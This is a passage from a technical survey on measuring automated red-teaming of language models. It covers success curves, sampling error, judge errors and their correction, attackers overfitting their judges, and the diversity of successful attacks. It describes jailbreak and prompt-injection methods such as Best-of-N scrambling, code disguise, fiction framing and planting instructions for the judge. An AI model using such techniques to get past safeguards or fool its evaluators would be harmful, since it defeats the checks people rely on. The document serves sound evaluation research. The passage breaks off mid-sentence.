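An attacker that leads at a small budget can fall behind at a larger one if its rival keeps improving. He et al. found this on Llama 3.1 8B, where TAP led Best-of-N by 60.5% to 43.5% after five target calls but trailed it by 91.5% to 96.0% after 100. A method with a fixed set of templates runs out of new things to try. CodeAttack, which disguises requests as programming tasks, achieved 62% of goals with one template and 95.5% with all eight, then stopped improving. If a paper reports results at only one budget, readers can't tell whether the ranking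 would hold at another.

When tries don't depend on one another, an evaluator can calculate the whole curve from stored results. If a goal has *b* successes among *M* stored tries, the chance that *k* tries picked at random include at least one success is

1 − C(*M* − *b*, *k*) / C(*M*, *k*)

where C(*M*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* tries from *M*. With 2 successes in 10 tries and *k* = 3, this is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. The evaluator averages the result over all goals.

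*Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) adds that the tries must differ. If the attacker sends the same prompt each time and the target always picks the most probable next word, a hundred tries give the same reply as one. The paper recommends counting the distinct replies as a check. The formula doesn't suit attackers such as PAIR either, because each attempt depends on the earlier ones. *Cortex* (2026) treats such a sequence as one trial with its own budget. The evaluator then has to plot successes in the order they occurred.

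A curve may also level off below 100% because the target can't do some of the tasks. An agent that can't complete a bank transfer when its user asks for one probably won't complete it for an attacker. To estimate this limit, Damianakis and Psounis gave Qwen3.6-35B each injected task as a user request and ran each one 50 times. They used the share of tasks it completed at least once as the approximate maximum success rate for an attacker. If a target can do only 80 of 100 tasks, an attacker that succeeds on 72 has achieved 90% of what was possible.

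But a flat curve may instead mean that the attacker has run out of new attacks to try. Ehghaghi and colleagues used GCG to find strings that worked on a small Qwen model and replayed them on a larger one. The success rate rose quickly and levelled off at about 15%, but other attacks might well have succeeded more often.

### What Best-of-N shows about large budgets

*Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the largest early tests of repeated tries. A program made up to 10,000 variations of each of 159 harmful requests by scrambling letters, changing capitalization and adding small errors. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, one try with the plain request succeeded on 0.6% of requests. The program succeeded on 41% within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. On GPT-4o, 100 tries per request were enough for a 50% success rate and cost $9 in total.

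Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate roughly followed a power law,

−log(ASR) = *aN*^−*b*

where *N* is the number of tries and *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. On a graph with logarithmic scales, this is a straight line. A line through the two results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet gives about 62% at 1,000 tries and 88% at 100,000. When Hughes and colleagues used the first 1,000 tries to predict the final success rate, they were off by 4.6 percentage points on average. The prediction was usually too low for targets on which the final rate was high.

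Some of their curves flattened because of the program's stopping rule, not because of the target or the attacker. The program stopped working on a request as soon as the judge flagged a reply as harmful. Human reviewers later judged some of these replies not harmful, so those requests counted as failures, even though the search might have succeeded if it had continued.

The law that Feng and colleagues use for the goals not yet achieved also has a constant exponent, *α*. If *α* were 0.4, about 40% of the remaining goals would remain unachieved after each tenfold increase in tries. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that the exponent is constant. In tests on small open models, it rose from about 0.1 at two tries to more than 2 at between 100 and 1,000 tries. Biroli's alternative model assumes fewer extremely hard goals than the beta distribution that Feng and colleagues use.

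Biroli fitted both statistical models to the first 100 tries on two Qwen models and predicted the results up to 10,000 tries. Biroli's model was off by a factor of about 1.2 in predicting the share of goals still unachieved, compared with 1.7 and 1.9 for the beta distribution. This hundredfold extrapolation is also much harder than the tenfold one on which Feng and colleagues did well.

Once an attacker has achieved nearly every goal on a finite list, the rest of the curve depends on the hardest one. With 400 goals and a lenient judge, Biroli's curve for the smaller Qwen model reached this point after only about 100 tries. *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models* (Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan, 2026) reports that prompt injection changes the growth in success from slow and polynomial to exponential. Biroli suspects that such exponential stretches come from short lists of goals.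 That explanation fits Biroli's own data, but those attacks used random changes to the prompt, so they don't show whether it also holds for prompt injection. The lenient judge also weakens Biroli's evidence, since a human check found that only 14% of the replies it flagged from the smaller model were harmful.

### Six scenarios against five

Sampling error matters most when successes are rare. Damianakis and Psounis also tested Claude Haiku 5.5, a much more robust model from Anthropic, on 97 AgentDojo scenarios. They report that AutoPI's success rate was 20% to 50% higher than its rivals'. The 20% comes from AutoPI's full version breaking 6 scenarios while PIMiner and Climbing the Hill broke 5 each. The 50% comes from the comparison with AutoDojo, which could run on only 57 of the scenarios. AutoDojo broke 4 of them and AutoPI broke 6.

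An evaluator can put a 95% confidence interval around each rate. This is a range of long-run success rates compatible with the result, calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95% of the time. For the Wilson interval, which *Cortex* uses, the two ends are the values of *p* that solve

(*p̂* − *p*)² = *z*²*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

where *p̂* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of test cases and *z* is 1.96.

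| Attacker | Scenarios broken | Success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoPI, full version | 6 of 97 | 6.2% | 2.9% to 12.8% |
| PIMiner | 5 of 97 | 5.2% | 2.2% to 11.5% |
| Climbing the Hill | 5 of 97 | 5.2% | 2.2% to 11.5% |
| The seed alone, tried once | 4 of 97 | 4.1% | 1.6% to 10.1% |

These results can't show which attacker is best because the intervals overlap almost completely. AutoPI also tries the seed first, so four of its six successes needed no search.

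The budgets were unequal too. AutoPI had up to 529 attempts per scenario, Climbing the Hill had 100, PIMiner had between 50 and 200, and AutoDojo had 30. Damianakis and Psounis did not set equal-cost budgets for Haiku because their cost figures exclude its usage fees.

AutoPI made about 44,500 attempts in this test, but *n* is still 97 because hundreds of attempts on one scenario don't show how the attacker would do on others. The effective sample size may be even smaller, since the same injected task can appear in several scenarios. *Cortex* notes that the interval is less reliable when test cases are related.

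### Paired comparisons and repeated runs

Separate confidence intervals for two attackers' success rates don't account for which goals each attacker achieved. When both attempt the same goals, only the goals that exactly one achieves help show which attacker is better, so a paired comparison uses only those.

Suppose attacker A achieves 60 of 200 goals and attacker B achieves 50. If B's 50 are all among A's 60, they differ on ten goals, and A achieves all ten. Between equally good attackers that differ on ten goals, a split that lopsided would happen about once in 500 comparisons. If A and B have only 25 goals in common, A achieves 35 that B misses, and B achieves 25 that A misses. A split at least that uneven would happen about a quarter of the time between equally good attackers. The success rates are the same in both cases, but only the first is good evidence that A is better. This method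 of comparing attackers only on the goals where they differ is called McNemar's test.

In the Haiku test, AutoPI's full version succeeded on two scenarios that the seed doesn't break, and no rival succeeded on more than one. Its comparison with each rival therefore probably depends on three scenarios at most.

Results also depend partly on luck because the attacker may write different attacks each time it runs. AutoPI's two versions each broke 6 of the 97 scenarios, but together they broke 7, so each broke one that the other missed. A one-scenario difference between AutoPI and a rival is no larger than this variation between AutoPI's own versions.

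Repeated runs show how much of a result comes from this kind of luck. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran every combination of attacker, target and benchmark with ten random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices. To avoid repeated runs, Hughes and colleagues redrew tries many times from a single stored run. Redrawing works for Best-of-N, whose tries are independent, but can't show how an adaptive search might have developed differently. For a trained attacker, the evaluator would ideally repeat the training too, since two training runs may produce different attacks.

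Repeated runs can't replace new test cases. Ten runs on the same 97 scenarios give a better estimate of the attacker's average on those scenarios, but they aren't equivalent to running it once on 970 different scenarios.

### Why robust targets need more test cases

The precision of a low success rate depends mostly on the number of successes. An attacker that succeeds on 5% of 97 scenarios has about five successes, so one more or fewer changes the rate by about a fifth. If it succeeds on half of them, one more or fewer changes the rate by only about a fiftieth.

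A standard formula gives the number of test cases needed to distinguish success rates *p*₁ and *p*₂:

*n* ≈ 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The factor 7.85 corresponds to the usual 95% standard of evidence and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Distinguishing 60% from 50% takes about 385 cases per attacker. Distinguishing 6 in 97 from 5 in 97, also a ratio of 1.2, takes about 7,900. Testing both attackers on the same scenarios reduces this considerably. If AutoPI continued to succeed where a rival failed in 2 of every 97 scenarios, and the rival succeeded where AutoPI failed in 1, about 2,300 shared scenarios would be enough. That is still more than twice the size of AgentDojo, and AutoPI would need about a million target calls if it made as many per scenario as in the Haiku test.

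If no attack on a target succeeds in *n* scenarios, the evaluator can still give an upper limit on the true success rate, which is about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. No successes in 97 scenarios would therefore be compatible with a rate of up to about 3%. Large differences on weaker targets take far fewer cases to detect. Climbing the Hill's lead over PIMiner on Qwen3.6-35B, 84.1% to 57.3% on 949 scenarios, is much too large to be sampling error.

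## Checking the judge that decides success

More test cases reduce sampling error, but they don't correct a judge's mistakes. A judge that marks a quarter of failed attacks as successes will still do so after ten thousand attempts, and the confidence interval will shrink around the wrong success rate.

### Kinds of judge

Evaluators use five main kinds of judge, which make different mistakes.

| Judge | How it decides | Failures it tends to accept | Successes it tends to miss |
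|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword match | Looks for refusal phrases and accepts any reply without one | Empty, garbled or off-topic replies | Replies that apologise and then comply |
| Trained classifier | Applies what it learned from replies that people had labelled | Harmless replies in alarming language | Harmful replies in an unfamiliar style |
| Language model with a rubric | Compares the reply with written criteria | Replies that sound harmful but contain nothing usable | Harm that the rubric covers but the model considers acceptable |
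| Program | Checks one specified fact, such as whether an agent issued a refund | Outcomes with an innocent cause | Harm by a route the program doesn't check |
| Human expert | Reads the reply against the criteria | Convincing nonsense outside the expert's field | Subtle harm, especially in a long batch |

Keyword matching is the cheapest judge and usually the least accurate. In the repeated-request test by Nguyen and colleagues, it counted more than twice as many successes as manual review did.

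A rubric is more flexible, but small changes to its wording can change the result. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, wrote 12 sets of instructions around the same definition of harm. Claude Sonnet 4.6 used each set to judge six targets' replies to 400 HarmBench requests. The share of DeepSeek V3's replies it judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The safest and least safe targets kept their ranks, but some in the middle changed order. Most of the variation came from requests about copyrighted text, where the rate moved by 39.6 percentage points. In every other category it moved by at most 5.4 points, so wording probably matters most where people would also disagree about what counts as harm. Without human labels, Zhang couldn't tell which instructions gave the most accurate verdicts.

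A judge may also ignore part of its rubric. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 judges and found that they could learn from new information but seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with their existing notion of safety. This is a problem for evaluators with unusual policies. If the shop forbids its chatbot to discuss a product recall, a general-purpose judge may not flag a helpful answer about the recall as a violation.

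Human verdicts are the usual standard for checking the other judges, but people make mistakes too. *The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) points out that telling whether bomb-making instructions are any good takes considerable expertise.

### How judge errors change the success rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that the judge accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it accepts. Let *a* be the true success rate. Real successes make up a share *a* of all attempts, and the judge accepts TPR of them. Failures make up the other 1 − *a*, and the judge accepts FPR of those. The expected measured rate is therefore

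measured rate = TPR·*a* + FPR·(1 − *a*)

If an attacker truly succeeds on 2% of attempts, a judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05 will report a success rate of about 6.7%. Real successes account for 1.8 percentage points of that, and the other 4.9 come from failed attempts that the judge marked as successes.

The same judge can also understate a high success rate, because there are then many successes it could miss and few failures it could mistake for successes. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that the two kinds of error cancel when the true success rate *a* equals FPR / (FPR + 1 − TPR). For a judge with a TPR of 0.9 and an FPR of 0.3, this happens at 75%, so the judge overstates lower rates and understates higher ones.

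An evaluator can't work out how far a comparison is off from the judge's overall accuracy alone. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed half the time on each of two targets and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. The judge has a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.30 on the first target, and a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the second. It errs equally often on both, but most of its errors on the first are failed attacks counted as successes, while most on the second are successes it missed.

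Judge errors can even reverse a ranking:

| | Target A | Target B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 30% | 20% |
| TPR | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Real successes accepted, as a share of all attempts | 27% | 18% |
| Failures accepted, as a share of all attempts | 3.5% | 20% |
| Measured success rate | 30.5% | 38% |

Target A is easier to break, but B looks easier because the judge mistakes failures for successes at five times the rate on B as on A. The same problem can arise when comparing two attackers on one target, if one attacker tends to produce failures that look like successes.

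Such differences occur in practice. Chouldechova and colleagues cite earlier work in which two judges often misclassified one type of safe reply from Claude 2.1 as harmful, an error they rarely made with other models. They also mention a judge that accepted replies made up entirely of the target model's internal markers.

An FPR that is tolerable for single replies can make ASR@*k* meaningless, because each extra try gives the judge another chance to wrongly accept a harmless reply. If a judge wrongly accepts 1% of harmless replies, and its mistakes are independent, it will record a success on 63% of goals after 100 tries even if the target never gives a harmful one.

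### Correcting a measured rate

Solving the formula for *a* gives

*a* = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

For target A this is (0.305 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 30%. For target B it is (0.38 − 0.25) / 0.65, or 20%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee and colleagues apply it to language-model judges.

The evaluator has to estimate TPR and FPR from a calibration set, which is a sample of replies that both people and the judge have labelled. The calibration set adds its own uncertainty. In the approximation that Lee and colleagues use, the variance of the corrected rate is

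[*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + (1 − *a*)²·FPR(1 − FPR)/*n*₀ + *a*²·TPR(1 − TPR)/*n*₁] / (TPR − FPR)²

where *m* is the measured rate, *n* is the number of test attempts, and *n*₀ and *n*₁ are the numbers of failures and successes in the calibration set.

Suppose the evaluator labels 100 failures and 100 successes for each target and runs so many test attempts that the first term hardly matters. The 95% margin is about ±4 points for A and ±11 points for B. The margin for the difference is also about ±11 points, more than the true difference of 10, so even 400 human labels would not reliably show that A is easier to break. Lee and colleagues recommend starting with a small pilot and then labelling more of whichever kind of reply contributes more uncertainty. For B that is failures, and labelling about 170 failures and 30 successes would reduce its margin to ±9 points.

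Calibrating the judge on one target and using the result for all of them saves work, but it can make the estimates less accurate. With A's error rates, the corrected figure for B would be (0.38 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 39%, which is slightly worse than no correction. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of failure in real data when judges graded two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, the judge Mistral Large had a TPR − FPR of 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5. Using one set of error rates for both models could produce a confident but wrong conclusion about which was more accurate.

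The correction divides by TPR − FPR, so it magnifies every error when that difference is small. If the difference is zero, the judge accepts failures at the same rate as successes, and its verdicts carry no information about which attacks succeeded. Fiedler recommends estimating the difference separately for each model, with a confidence interval, before trusting any corrected comparison.

### How reliable judges are under attack

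Developers usually test a new judge on a fixed set of labelled replies and report how often it agrees with people. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested how reliable such results are. They ran four classifiers on 100 replies, half of them harmful. Then they had a language model rewrite the replies as bullet points, news reports or stories. People gave the new versions almost exactly the same labels as the originals.

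| Classifier | Harmful replies missed | Harmless replies accepted | Harmful replies missed after rewriting as stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 2% | 12% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 12% | 2% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 12% | 22% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 10% | 70% |

With only 50 harmful replies, each one changes these rates by two points. Still, the increase for HarmBench's classifier means 12 more missed replies. An attacker that frames its requests as fiction tends to get stories back, so this judge would probably miss more of its successes than a rival attacker's.

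Eiras and colleagues also added text to the replies to mislead the judge. With one such addition, WildGuard classified every harmful reply as safe, although it had been the most accurate of the four judges on the original replies. A judge that is accurate on ordinary replies may therefore still fail when something is optimising against it.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests judges on the output of actual attacks. It uses 100 HarmBench goals, four open models and five methods: plain requests, GCG, a version of GCG that uses a judge's feedback, Best-of-N and PAIR. A first judge screened the replies, and people rated 6,642 of those it accepted on a five-point scale. They found only 1,437 (22%) harmful.

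The researchers then tested four other judges on a balanced selection of 2,746 of these replies, on which guessing would be right half the time. HarmBench's classifier was right on 45% of the replies that Llama 3.1 8B gave to plain requests and 58% of those from the larger Gemma model. Changing the score needed to count as a success couldn't solve the problem. On Llama's replies, a judge called JailJudge scored a randomly chosen harmful reply above a randomly chosen harmless one between 48% and 64% of the time, depending on the attack.

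The judges look worse on this sample than they would on a full set of replies. Every reply in the sample had already passed one judge, so nearly all the plain refusals, which are easy to classify, are missing. The near-chance results therefore apply to difficult cases. But a reported success rate counts the replies a judge accepts, so errors on these cases matter a great deal.

A panel of judges didn't help much, because the judges tended to make the same mistakes. On several goals they agreed almost unanimously and were usually wrong. When three judges had all misjudged a reply, the fourth could be right as little as 17% of the time. Agreement between judges is therefore weak evidence that they are correct, unless someone has compared their verdicts with human labels.

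### How an attacker overfits its judge

An automated red-teamer searches for attacks that the judge will count as successes, so it finds the judge's mistakes as well as the target's. Judge errors therefore do more damage than they would if they fell at random on attacks chosen in advance.

Suppose an attacker writes 100 messages for one goal, and 2 of them work. A judge with a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.05 will accept, on average, 1.8 of the 2 successes and 4.9 of the 98 failures. Nearly three quarters of the messages it accepts are therefore failures. If the search stops at the first accepted message, it will usually stop at one that doesn't work.

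Training the attacker by reinforcement learning with the same judge makes this worse. Most of the rewards would go to failed attacks, and if the judge regularly mistakes some style of reply for a success, the attacker will learn to elicit that style. The FPR on the attacker's output will then rise far above 0.05, and an evaluator who measured the judge's errors only before training would not notice.

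Best-of-N involves no training, but it samples many replies and keeps one that the judge accepts. In one comparison, *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that best-of-N had the highest measured success rate of the attacks, but the lowest after multiplying each rate by the share of accepted replies that people found harmful. The paper also tracked several attacks as their searches progressed and found that later replies were not consistently more harmful than earlier ones, so the extra optimisation may have exploited quirks of the judge.

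*REPRO* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports a 100% success rate on all 36 of its targets. Its attacker evolves a population of prompts, and a single judge, Qwen3-8B, scores the candidates. The search stops the first time this judge accepts one, and the same judge's verdict is the reported result. The longest search took 5,589 target calls. A judge that wrongly accepted one harmless reply in a thousand would almost certainly accept one in a search of that length.

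To check their judge, Qwen3-8B, Alotaibi and Ahmed had GPT-4 and a Mistral model judge 365 stored replies. Qwen3-8B was the most lenient of the three by their published counts, accepting 237 replies to Mistral's 223 and GPT-4's 189, although they conclude that it was the strictest. GPT-4 rejected 54 (23%) of the replies that Qwen3-8B accepted. Agreement also varied by target model. All three judges gave the same verdict on 97% of the sampled replies from GPT-4o-mini in one test, but on only 61% of those from Grok 4.1. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that they still need a trustworthy judge that played no part in the search.

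*AGENTICRED* (Yuan, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. In this system, a language model designs entire attack programs, and the system keeps those with the highest success rates under HarmBench's classifier. The best programs reached 96%, 98% and 100% on three open models. A second judge, StrongREJECT, gave them average scores of 0.58, 0.59 and 0.85 out of 1. StrongREJECT grades the quality of each reply, so these scores are not success rates, and the lower numbers don't prove overfitting. The programs also kept a large lead over an older attacker, AutoDAN-Turbo, which scored 0.12 and 0.23 on the first two models. Programs that had only learned to exploit the first judge's quirks would probably have lost that lead.

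Yuan and colleagues also had five people assess 200 replies. The error rates they report imply that 148 were real successes and 52 were failures. HarmBench's classifier missed 10 of the successes and accepted 13 of the failures, so its total of 151 successes was nearly right, but its FPR was 25%. If the same error rates held on a robust target with a true success rate of 5%, the classifier would report 28%. The reported rate would probably be lower in practice, because most failures on such a target are plain refusals, but a judge that works well on a weak target still needs to be checked again on a strong one.

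The clearest sign of overfitting is a success rate that falls sharply when a second judge or a person scores the same replies. Reading a few dozen replies that the first judge accepted often shows why. They may be empty, answer a different question, or promise forbidden information and then give only generalities. Another warning sign is a measured success rate that keeps rising during training while human ratings stay flat.

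### Whether the elicited answer is useful

A target can comply with a harmful request and still give a worthless answer. Souly and colleagues introduced StrongREJECT in 2024 to deal with these "empty jailbreaks". Its judge assesses how specific and convincing a reply is, as well as whether the target refused. This is clearly better than counting refusals, but a convincing answer can still be wrong, and the judge may lack the information to detect the error.

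Nikolić and colleagues avoided this problem by using questions with known answers. They trained or instructed models to refuse mathematics or biology questions, attacked them, and checked the answers by program. For one test they reworded harmless arithmetic problems so that they seemed to be about bombs or drugs, which made Claude 3.5 Haiku refuse most of them without special training. They define the jailbreak tax as the share of the original accuracy that an attack destroys:

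tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the attack) / original accuracy

The second accuracy includes only the questions on which the attack got past the refusal. Without safeguards, Llama 3.1 70B solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. PAIR's tax on that set was about 91%, so the model solved around 8% of the problems on which PAIR got past the refusal. On the reworded problems, PAIR and TAP got answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku more than 99% of the time, but accuracy was up to 26% lower than on similar problems about harmless topics.

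The tax, or loss of accuracy, was avoidable even with the safeguards in place. When Nikolić and colleagues added an instruction that cancelled the ban, Llama kept its full accuracy. An attack that first showed the model many examples of compliance also reduced accuracy only a little. PAIR and TAP rewrite the request or surround it with a new scenario, which can confuse the target or change the question. Across the eight attacks, the success rate did not reliably predict how much accuracy the model lost.

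Counting only correct answers can change which attacker looks more dangerous. If one attacker gets an answer on 80% of goals but only a tenth of those answers are correct, it gets correct answers on 8% of goals. Another attacker that gets an answer on 40% of goals, with nine tenths of them correct, gets correct answers on 36% of goals.

Mathematics is only a stand-in for harmful tasks, and an attack may damage reasoning more than it damages recall of a dangerous fact. Nikolić and colleagues suggest that companies give researchers access to versions of their models without safeguards. Researchers could then measure the jailbreak tax on real harmful tasks with checkable results, for instance in cybersecurity.

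Whether an answer must be useful to count as a success depends on the purpose of the test. The human raters in *A Coin Flip for Safety* counted an attempt to comply as a success even if the answer contained errors, as HarmBench does. That suits a developer who wants the target to refuse. Someone estimating how much the model could help a criminal needs to know whether the answers work, and would do better to report usefulness as a separate figure.

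### When a program can verify success

Many of these difficulties disappear if a program can check the outcome, as in the password test, because the check doesn't require judging harm and writing style can't affect the result.

A program that searches the chatbot's replies for the password can still misjudge whether the chatbot leaked it. The shop's password was the name of a fruit, so an attacker could list every fruit it can generate and ask the chatbot to repeat the list. The program would count the reply as a leak because it contains the password, even though the chatbot revealed nothing. The program would also miss a real leak if the chatbot spelled the password backwards. A long random password prevents the first error, and searching for common ways of disguising the password makes the second less likely.

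Programs that check an agent's actions have similar gaps. Suppose the program checks for a refund of $100 to the attacker's account. It will record the attack as failed if the agent tries to pay but the simulated payment system returns an error, or if the agent sends $99. It will also miss any customer's address the agent gives away. If the user had asked for the same refund, the program will count an ordinary transaction as a successful attack. Running each task once without the attack catches this last error, because anything the program flags in that run is a false positive.

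An exact check removes most disagreement about whether the specified event occurred. Someone still has to decide whether that event defines the harm well, and check some of the agent's records for harm the definition leaves out.

### Auditing the verdicts

The judge that guides an attacker during training shouldn't also produce its final score. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues, 2026) describes attackers built at NVIDIA that were trained with one judge and tested with another. During training, a language model used a rubric to reward their attacks. For the final test, the researchers tested them on eliciting kinds of misbehaviour they had not trained on, and scored the replies with detectors from garak, an open-source tool for finding weaknesses in language models. The trained attackers still did better than the same model without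 training, which would be unlikely if they had learned only to score well with the first judge. The results on the kinds of goals used in training are less independent, because the model that scored them also wrote the rubrics.

A second language model is a weaker safeguard, because it may share the first one's mistakes. To find out whether it does, an evaluator needs human labels for every combination of attacker and target. Labellers shouldn't know which attacker or target was involved, or what the judge decided. They should see the original goal rather than the attacker's rewritten version, because an attacker can turn a harmful request into a harmless one and then get a good answer to it.

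The audit has to include replies that the judge rejected. Suppose the judge accepts 300 of 1,000 replies, and people label 100 accepted and 100 rejected ones, chosen at random. They find 70 real successes in the first group and 5 in the second. The estimated true rate is

0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.05 = 24.5%

An audit of the accepted replies alone would give 21%, because it leaves out the successes that the judge missed. The corrected rates in *A Coin Flip for Safety* may be somewhat too low for the same reason. The researchers labelled no rejected replies because nearly all were refusals, and a thorough search would have used up their budget. Labelling 200 replies for each combination of two attackers and three targets takes 1,200 labels.

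*A Coin Flip for Safety* also recommends continuing the search for each goal until the judge has accepted several replies. If each accepted reply had a 22% chance of being a real success, independently of the others, ten of them would include at least one real success 92% of the time. Assuming independence is optimistic, since a judge that applies the wrong criteria to a goal may be wrong about all ten replies. Another option is to keep only the goals that judges assess accurately. With the 41 goals out of 100 that were easiest to judge, average accuracy rose from below 60% to 70%. That still leaves a 30% error rate, and the selection could leave out subtle harms that matter.

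Finally, someone has to check whether the attacks themselves were valid. A reply can be harmful even though the attack violated the threat model, for example by using too many messages. An attacker can also put the forbidden information in its own message and ask the target to summarise it, so that the target adds nothing, or get the target to include instructions to the judge on how to rule. This check works best after the human labelling, because reading the attacks could reveal which attacker wrote them. If 10 of 60 successes on 200 goals turn out to be invalid, the success rate is 50 out of 200, or 25%. The 10 goals stay in the total because the attacker tried them and didn't find a valid attack.

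## Measuring how varied the successful attacks are

The success rate is the same whether fifty verified successes are fifty different attacks or one attack worded fifty ways, so it can hide a serious weakness. *OpenRT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models with a toolkit of 37 attack methods. One method succeeded against Grok 4.1 Fast in 1.5% of cases, and another succeeded in 90.5%. An attacker that had learned only the weaker method would have made this model look safe.

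### Why an attacker rewarded for success repeats itself

Reinforcement learning maximises the attacker's average reward, which is the sum of π(*x*)·*r*(*x*) over all messages *x*, where π(*x*) is the probability that the attacker writes *x* and *r*(*x*) is how often *x* succeeds. Suppose posing as the store manager gets the shop's password 90% of the time, and pretending to run a systems check gets it 85% of the time. Using the systems check lowers the average, so the attacker with the highest average reward never uses it. If both pretexts work 90% of the time, any mixture of them gets the same reward, but training tends to reinforce whichever one the attacker happened to use more at the start.

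Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, blame mode collapse on this convergence and on the lack of any reward for trying something new. The penalty that Perez and colleagues used for straying from the original way of writing trades success for variety. If β is the weight of the penalty and π₀(*x*) is the probability that the untrained model writes *x*, the best attacker writes *x* with a probability proportional to

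π₀(*x*) · exp(*r*(*x*)/β)

If the untrained model used both pretexts equally often, training with β = 0.01 makes the manager pretext about 150 times as common as the systems check. With β = 0.1 it is only 1.6 times as common, but the attacker may still send many useless messages. For example, if one in 10,000 of the untrained model's messages works 90% of the time and the rest never work, more than half of the trained attacker's messages will be useless.

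Hong and colleagues tried several penalty weights and found none that gave both varied and effective attacks. Making the attacker's choice of words more random helped, but not nearly enough. Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, removed the penalty because even a weight of 0.01 made their prompt-injection attacker noticeably weaker. The attacker tended to settle on a single pattern in each training run, though the pattern could vary with the random seed. One pattern was so rigid that pasting each goal between the same opening and closing sentences could have replaced the attacker. This suggests a quick test for mode collapse. If a fixed template taken from one success works as often as the attacker does, the attacker has probably found only one attack.

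Attackers that don't use reinforcement learning can also become repetitive. Damianakis and Psounis report that two of PIMiner's seven strategies supply about 80% of the examples it gives its attacker model.

### Which attacks to compare

A program that writes random sentences would score well on most measures of variety, so evaluators should measure variety only among the attacks that worked. In *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) trained an attacker against Llama 2 7B Chat with novelty rewards like those of Hong's team. The mean distance between its messages was 0.85, but none succeeded. Lee and Kim's own attacker had a lower mean distance, 0.68, and a success rate of 63%.

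Hong and colleagues measure variety only among messages whose replies exceed a toxicity threshold. Other papers also include unsuccessful attacks. Lee and colleagues' main distances cover all 10,000 messages that each attacker wrote, though they also break the results down by how toxic the replies were. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) defines its main diversity score over all the rewritten prompts, of which only 13% to 26% succeeded on average, depending on the method.

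Leaving out the failures creates a smaller problem, because attackers then have different numbers of attacks, and some measures rise or fall with that number. To correct for this, an evaluator can draw the same number of successes at random from each attacker, calculate the score, and average it over many draws.

The wording of the goals can also make attacks look more varied than they are. If an attacker wraps 100 different requests in the same fictional story, the messages will look different because the requests differ. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) describes an example from work at OpenAI, in which two attacks had quite different goals but both asked for a satirical opinion article.

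The simplest remedy is to replace the goal's wording with a placeholder before comparing the attacks. This fails if the attacker has paraphrased the goal. Beutel and colleagues instead work with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They find the directions in which the embeddings of the goals vary and remove those directions from every attack:

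φ_style = φ − φ*P*

where φ is the attack's embedding and φ*P* is the part of it that lies along the goal directions. For example, take two attacks with embeddings (3, 4) and (−3, 4), and suppose the goals vary only along the first number. The cosine distance between the attacks, a standard measure explained below, is 0.72. With the first number removed, both attacks become (0, 4), and the distance is zero.

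The correction made a large difference in Beutel and colleagues' prompt-injection test. Before it, four attackers had mean distances between 0.20 and 0.23, so they looked about equally varied. With the goals removed, the distances ranged from 0.50 to 0.78. One attacker wrote nearly the same message each time it returned to a goal, yet it scored 0.21 before the correction and 0.56 after, roughly in line with the others. Neither figure revealed the repetition, possibly because the researchers compared attacks made at the same step, mostly on different goals. An evaluator should therefore also compare repeated attacks on the same goal.

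### Word overlap, embedding distance and the Vendi score

Self-BLEU measures how much wording the attacks share. It scores each attack with BLEU, a machine translation metric that counts how many of a text's short word sequences also occur in reference texts, and uses the other attacks as the references. Evaluators usually report one minus the average score, so a higher number means more variety.

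The diversity score depends on the length of the word sequences compared. "The shop closes at nine" shares four of its five words with "the shop opens at nine", but only two of its four word pairs. Leaving aside BLEU's correction for short texts, the diversity score is 0.2 with single words and 0.5 with pairs. Deng and colleagues use single words, while Hong and colleagues average over sequences of two to five words, so the two papers' scores aren't comparable. A larger set of attacks also lowers the score if all the other attacks serve as references at once, because each attack has more chances of a match.

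Embedding distance is meant to measure differences in meaning. The cosine similarity of two embeddings is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common, and the distance is one minus the similarity. For *n* attacks, the mean pairwise distance is

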